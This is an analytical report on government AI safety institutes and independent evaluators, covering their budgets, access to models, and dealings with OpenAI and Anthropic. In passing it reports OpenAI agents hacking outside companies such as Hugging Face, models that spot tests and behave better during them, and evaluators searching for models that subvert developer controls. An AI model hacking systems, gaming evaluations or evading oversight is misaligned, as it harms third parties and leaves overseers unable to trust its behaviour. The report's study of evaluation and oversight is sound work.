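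CAISI's role shrank in other ways. The June order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. In July the White House launched a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws and named several departments as participants, but not CAISI, NDTV reports.

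#### Closer to the White House

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. By November the office's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story based on accounts from two former officials.

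Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. The second view deserves some weight, because Cross found that experts do better when they can reach decision-makers, and Leung's post in Downing Street is one of the British institute's advantages. But the institute also has its own budget and still publishes much of its work, so ministers cannot easily ignore a finding unnoticed. The American office now has more contact with decision-makers but has lost most of its contact with the public, and whether that helps will probably become clear when it first makes a finding the White House dislikes.

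Congress is friendlier to CAISI. In June, the House science committee unanimously passed a bill that would give the office a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported that amount. Kratsios himself told the committee that CAISI could use more money, because the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, though a president could still ignore its advice.

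### China

Chinese scientists and former officials built a counterpart to other governments' AI offices without creating a new agency. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs how they did it from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

When Britain and the United States opened their institutes, several Chinese experts already had contacts on both sides. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, helps organise meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on AI's most serious risks. President Xi Jinping publicly praised him in a letter in 2024. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advised the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying had been a vice minister of foreign affairs, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had briefed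 the UN Security Council. They are brokers of the kind Burt described, and in their case both sides valued the connection.

At a Beijing conference in June 2024, after prompting from the American-based physicist Max Tegmark, several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have an AI safety institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes and put up websites, hoping to become the national one. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network that includes most of the main contenders, among them Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

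As of mid-2025, CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it more to get into international discussions than out of fear of catastrophe.

Some members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology examined 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025 and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy anonymises most of its results, so readers usually can't tell which company has a problem. Singer and colleagues also describe a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments, with 17 signatories that include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

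Unlike most policy entrepreneurs, the founders succeeded in creating an institution, but there is less evidence that they changed what Chinese companies must do. In April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account mentioned "unprecedented risks" and systems for monitoring and emergency response. The founders may have influenced that language, but the leadership could have arrived at it without them, and it falls well short of requiring companies to test models before release.

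### The European Union

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, so the office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. It planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists.

The British and American offices have to ask companies for access to their models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to it, including its source code. It can order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

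These powers make European officials less dependent on companies' goodwill than British testers, who might not receive a company's next model if they upset it. Companies can't legally refuse the European officials, and most large developers would be reluctant to give up the European market. Personal relationships still matter for learning what to ask, because a legal right to examine a model is of little use to staff who don't know which tests would reveal a danger. The Commission competes with everybody else for the few specialists who do know.

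The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It is therefore too early to judge whether the Commission will use its powers against an American company. Meanwhile, the American office's mandate, as NIST sets it out, now includes representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

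### Comparing the four

Published comparisons of British and American funding disagree, mostly because they count the American budget differently. The Associated Press says the American office has about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the American office. The Associated Press counts only the American office's annual $10 million. Transformer seems to add half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

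| | UK institute | US office | CnAISDA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Under a third of the British number | None of its own in mid-2025 | About 140 planned |
| Money | Roughly $80–90m a year | $10m a year, plus a loan | No separate budget in mid-2025 | Paid from EU funds |
| Access to models | By consent, including unreleased ones | By voluntary agreement, including unreleased ones | None of its own; some members test Chinese models | A legal right, enforceable since August 2026 |
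| Political cover | Kept by two governments | Support in Congress, little control over its own fate | Government backing, on unclear terms | A basis in EU law |

A small budget cannot fully explain why the American office had little effect on the decision about Fable. The office had some of the best technical staff in Washington and completed dozens of evaluations with the money it had. More staff might have found more weaknesses, but nobody had to act on the ones it did find. Access to unreleased models doesn't explain the difference with Britain either, because both offices had it.

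Political cover comes closer to explaining why the British and American offices fared differently. In Britain, the institute's founders made it the place the government goes for advice on advanced AI, and the next government had no quarrel with the companies that supplied the models. In Washington, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the national cyber director and several White House advisers were competing to control AI policy, and the administration was fighting one of the main AI companies. An office in that position can lack defenders even if everyone finds it useful.

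The comparison is flawed because decisions about the most advanced American companies affect jobs, share prices and national power far more in the United States than in Britain. The British government does not have to decide whether to shut down Anthropic's best model. The British institute may keep its good relations partly because its findings pose less of a threat, and those relations could worsen if Parliament gave it the power to block a release.

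### The international network and its new name

The offices also have ties with each other. In November 2024, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco and became its chair. The members were nine countries and the European Union, and did not include China. Around the time of the launch, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and more languages.

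The network's members soon had reason to worry about its founder, the United States. Singer and colleagues report that the United States had promised $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration then largely dismantled. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

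In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. In 2026 the network published consensus papers on how to evaluate advanced AI.

The network may have changed its name to keep the United States as a member. The administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute while leaving the work much as it was, and American officials might have found it hard to stay in a network with that word in its title. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that British and American testers could still work together and publish, even after the reported order to stop. Nobody can say whether they would have lost that contact under the old name, but preserving it seems worth the change.

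The other three renamings show that little can be learned about an office from its name alone. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" came with a narrower job, so it reflected a real change of aim. CAISI's 2025 renaming mostly did not reflect such a change. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this had almost nothing to do with the office itself. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

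The network's aim has probably narrowed. "Measurement" covers how to find out what a model can do. "Safety" also included the question of how much danger is too much, which 27 nations at the Seoul summit had agreed to work on together. Members can agree on how to run a hacking test while disagreeing completely about how to respond to a bad result. They may be able to agree only on methods, because the EU AI Office enforces a law and the American office is under instructions to resist burdensome foreign rules.

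Voß and Simons's account of instrument constituencies fits this history better than the other theories do. Specialists in testing first offered it as protection against catastrophe. Under new governments they offered it as a defence against hackers and biological weapons, and then as a way to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Many of the people using the tool stayed as its purpose changed. They may have been sincere throughout, since a good test of hacking ability serves all three purposes. But a test built to compare countries may miss a danger that doesn't affect the ranking, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

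### Reports by panels of scientists

Governments have also tried to get scientists to agree on the evidence before anyone argues about policy. After Bletchley, Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It describes what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, but makes no recommendations. Singer and colleagues note that three prominent Chinese scientists helped to oversee the first edition and that an employee of a Beijing safety organisation was among its writers, so it included people whom the network of institutes leaves out. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with a similar task and a wider membership of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and report every year. The United States voted against their appointment. Both bodies can show officials where specialists from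 rival countries agree, though the specialists don't always reach their views independently. Bengio also helped to write the 2023 paper on testing before release and the EU's Code of Practice, so an official who finds the same point in all three documents may partly be reading one person's view. A panel of 40 is less exposed to this problem, unless its members all learned about AI risk from the same report.

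## Independent evaluators and the companies they test

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, but an independent evaluator needs a company's invitation to see anything the public can't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research to investigate. The investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

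If depending on companies for access makes evaluators lenient, that is good evidence for the theory that these networks serve the companies. By late 2026, METR at least had published enough work to look for signs of such leniency.

### From invitation to published report

Most tests begin with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, all of Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. METR can also test an American model once it is public, but the results come too late to affect the decision to release it.

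The company being tested decides how much the evaluator sees and for how long. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and ended up with four business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

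Payment arrangements vary. METR takes no money from companies for its evaluations, but they let it use their models for free. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is also working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers computing costs and supplies the equipment. Anthropic pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's general approach. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, the company compensates assessors with money or cheap computing and never ties payment to a favourable result.

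The company usually sees a draft of the evaluator's report before publication. It has a legitimate reason to check for trade secrets, but a model's design can be both a trade secret and evidence about the model's risks. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Agreements differ most on whether the company can only remove confidential details or block the whole report.

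After a critical finding, the company can fix the problem, change its own claims or do nothing. Transluce has negotiated an agreement to also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to delay models. The committee has formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, according to testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the foundation's oversight of OpenAI. But the reasons for those delays are not public, and the committee is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

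### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 METR reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's regular risk reports. The first review covered the danger that models would automate AI research, and METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not support the conclusion it drew. Anthropic agreed to revise the report. In May, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that took the planned changes into account, and an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see METR's objections from before Anthropic responded.

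In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. However, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, so their reassurance will not hold as the models improve.

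Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, the reviewers judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor wording changes, clarifications and improvements to their methodology. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because reviewers who know a company can veto their work may leave things out before the company sees it. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not collect much evidence of their own.

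METR had far more access for a third review, published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the review's conclusions.

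METR didn't become noticeably gentler as its access grew, and Anthropic gave it more access after it had criticised the February report. This counts against the theory that evaluators end up serving companies, at least for METR and Anthropic in 2026. But Anthropic still chose the threshold, so an evaluator may be free to say that a model has crossed a threshold and still have no say in where it is set. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

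### METR's money

METR can afford to refuse companies' money because donors have been generous. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop these tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her team, then called ARC Evals, helped invent frontier safety policies and became METR in December 2023. It had 20 employees in 2024 and still has fewer than 50.

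METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. That October it announced about $17 million from a group of donors, its share of a $38 million project with RAND (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). A year later METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). That is about five times its 2024 contributions, although donors may spread the payments over several years.

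Donations protect METR from pressure by the companies it tests, but could expose it to pressure from donors. People who pay for research on AI catastrophes are mostly worried about them already, and might lose interest if METR kept finding nothing to worry about. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's risks were low is some evidence that it doesn't simply tell its donors what they expect to hear.

METR also discloses ties that don't involve payment. It says its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule against any past connection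 would exclude many qualified evaluators.

### The promises of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Altman matched the pledge, promising evaluators "employee-like access". These "embedded evaluators" can watch how a company trains a model, read internal records and question staff, rather than test the finished model from outside for a week.

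Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose Faculty business leads the work. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says the two develop products together for regulated industries. Faculty's testers may be honest, but a harsh report could embarrass colleagues whose business depends on customers trusting Anthropic's models.

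More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. They also wanted companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with as much access as the companies' own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Tom's Guide describes an open letter, probably the same one, that called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

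President Trump presented a one-page voluntary accord, signed by six technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, at a White House lunch on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government took on no power to enforce it, and the companies remained free to choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators could see.

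In September, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Anthropic had supported both bills since August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, so its endorsement can't have done much to get them passed.

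In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. This access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. It also encouraged its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

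Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is there because Anthropic wants it to be, whereas a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

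Both sides could be partly right. The three researchers had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so they may have broken a rule about sensitive information while helping outsiders understand an accident. To decide between the accounts, someone would need to know what they shared, whether OpenAI had authorised it, and what happened to other employees who broke the same rule.

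Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. Granovetter's work on weak ties suggests that news often travels through casual contact with people in other groups, and an evaluator who hears only from people the company has chosen will probably miss things. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

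### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares some of the terms with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the company's risk assessment staff see them | Its own findings, minus narrow redactions that it can question publicly |
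| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, over six weeks | Its own report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

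METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

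Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's team of six, which looks for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so that employee could hardly report a safety problem to Apollo in confidence.

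Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's conditions unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also may not publish results about internal models, which matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were using or testing internally.

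OpenAI delivered less in November than Altman had promised. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to the company's internal messaging system, and Zvi notes that none is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. It also said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The plan to give Transluce broader access in early 2027 will be an early test of that.

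Companies can influence an assessment by deciding what the evaluator studies, even if they never edit the report. This resembles the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees described. For example, Apollo could report honestly on whether models subvert controls, and the public would still not know whether managers ignored a warning.

### The credit-rating comparison

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the bonds they sold, and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many bonds that were backed by risky mortgages and later failed. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks AI audits could fail in the same way, because companies choose and often pay their auditors.

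Letting a company choose which evaluation to publish can keep a flaw hidden even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that hires one of them at random has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it can see all three reports in private and publish only the best, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, because only one evaluator has to miss the flaw. If all three publish, the flaw stays hidden just 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

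The comparison fits commercial testers best. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. It will eventually have to earn a return for its investors. In 2025 Scale AI became the first independent evaluator for the US testing institute. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government.

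METR and Transluce don't depend on fees in this way, but they need access as much as a rating agency needed customers. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. The evaluators may be more dependent than the agencies were, because an agency that lost one bank had many others to rate, while only a handful of companies make the models that METR most wants to test.

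There is little sign so far that companies choose evaluators for favourable reviews. Anthropic didn't replace METR with a friendlier reviewer after METR criticised it. OpenAI also invited METR back after the Hugging Face report, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. But companies have been under intense public scrutiny, and may be less patient with critical evaluators when it eases.

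The agencies' ratings also had more official weight, because rules barred some investors from holding bonds that weren't highly rated. Sellers therefore needed a good rating whether or not anyone believed it. An AI company doesn't yet need an evaluator's approval to release a model. If a future law requires a favourable audit, companies will have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the comparison with rating agencies will be closer.

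Ratings also failed because the agencies' methods were poor, and AI evaluators admit to the same problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Models increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them. Mallen does think there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Even so, independence alone is unlikely to make the tests accurate.

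### Pooled money, equal access and legal duties

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic also thinks evaluators' funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. A fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, which would help most with commercial testers like Faculty. It would do less for METR or Transluce, because companies would still decide which evaluators get access. Someone would also have to choose which evaluators the fund supports, and if companies controlled it, evaluators could again depend financially on the companies they test.

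Admitting several evaluators with equal access would help with both choice and error. In the example above, three evaluators who all publish almost never all miss the flaw, but only if their mistakes are independent, and teams that learned the same methods from the same people might miss it together. Admitting more evaluators also increases the risk of leaks, since every outsider with access to unreleased models could reveal secrets about them.

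Editorial control seems the easiest remedy to adopt because METR already has most of it at Anthropic. Some evaluators also negotiate a right to describe what a company withheld and how that affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This lets a company protect a real secret without leaving readers to assume the evaluator saw everything, but it can't help with questions the evaluator never had permission to study.

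The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works mainly on how audits should be done. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Its framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 47 co-authors. It defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. In a pilot at Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for the test, and could let a government use secret questions.

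Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks only a legal duty can change the balance of power, because companies "can almost dictate terms". Illinois passed a law creating such a duty in July 2026, with AVERI's support. From January 2028, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Developers will still pick their own auditors, and a compliance audit may show that a developer followed its own rules without showing that the rules were good enough.

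In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license verification organisations to check AI companies. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft its language, argues that without public oversight evaluators could depend on large companies for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping". OpenAI also supports this part of the bill. Licensing could stop companies from hiring obviously weak auditors, but it would do little about small differences in strictness among licensed ones. The government would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad auditor, and the American office is small and politically exposed, so this would not be easy.

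A legal requirement can weaken an audit as well as strengthen it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when only the law makes them carry out an assessment, and that evaluators may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that voluntary tests may be a performance to reassure the public. Both could probably be right about different companies, since a careful company might learn less from a compulsory audit than from one it wanted, and a careless one might never ask for an audit at all.

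A sensible law might therefore guarantee evaluators at least 20 business days, private interviews with staff and a right to publish, without listing the tests they must run. Courts can also uncover facts, because they can order a company to produce documents, which no evaluator can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

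Many of the people asking for mandatory audits would benefit from them. Evaluators would get more work and more authority, and their organisations would be easier to fund. This fits Voß and Simons's idea of an instrument constituency quite well. Having this interest doesn't make the evaluators wrong, but an official should ask them how an audit compares with other measures, such as product liability.

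### A network or separate spokes?

Evaluators have many ties to each other. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face hack together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that publishes AEF-1. Many evaluators supported the September letter. They share a vocabulary, a standard for describing the conditions of their work, and a wish for better access. On these questions they form their own network, which is perhaps closer to Haas's idea of an epistemic community than the wider AI safety community is.

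Evaluators share much less of what they find. METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. If colleagues inside METR can't discuss such a model freely, people at Apollo and Transluce are unlikely to hear about it. The companies also negotiate with each evaluator separately, so an evaluator that accepts poor terms can weaken the position of the others.

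OpenAI's four assessors make six possible pairs, and its clustering is the share of those pairs that have a tie. If a tie means exchanging confidential findings, and none of the assessors can do so, the clustering is 0 and each assessor is linked only to OpenAI. If a tie means following a common standard, and three of the four follow it, three of the six pairs have a tie and the clustering is 0.5. The evaluators form a network when they argue for rules but have few ties to each other when they test models.

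The Atlantic Council similarly complains that testing bodies in general are plentiful but have too few ways to cooperate. Common reporting standards would help, as would a secure way for evaluators to share findings about the same failure. Companies might object that this would spread their secrets to rivals. More contact could also make the evaluators less independent of each other, which would reduce the benefit of having several.

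METR comes closest to linking the separate parts of this network. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, belongs to a consortium run by the US testing office's parent agency, partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that four rival companies used internally. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

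METR is therefore a broker in Burt's sense. It can notice that several companies have the same weakness even if none of them would tell the others. That is valuable, but an error in METR's methods could spread to five companies and three governments, and each could take the others' agreement as confirmation.
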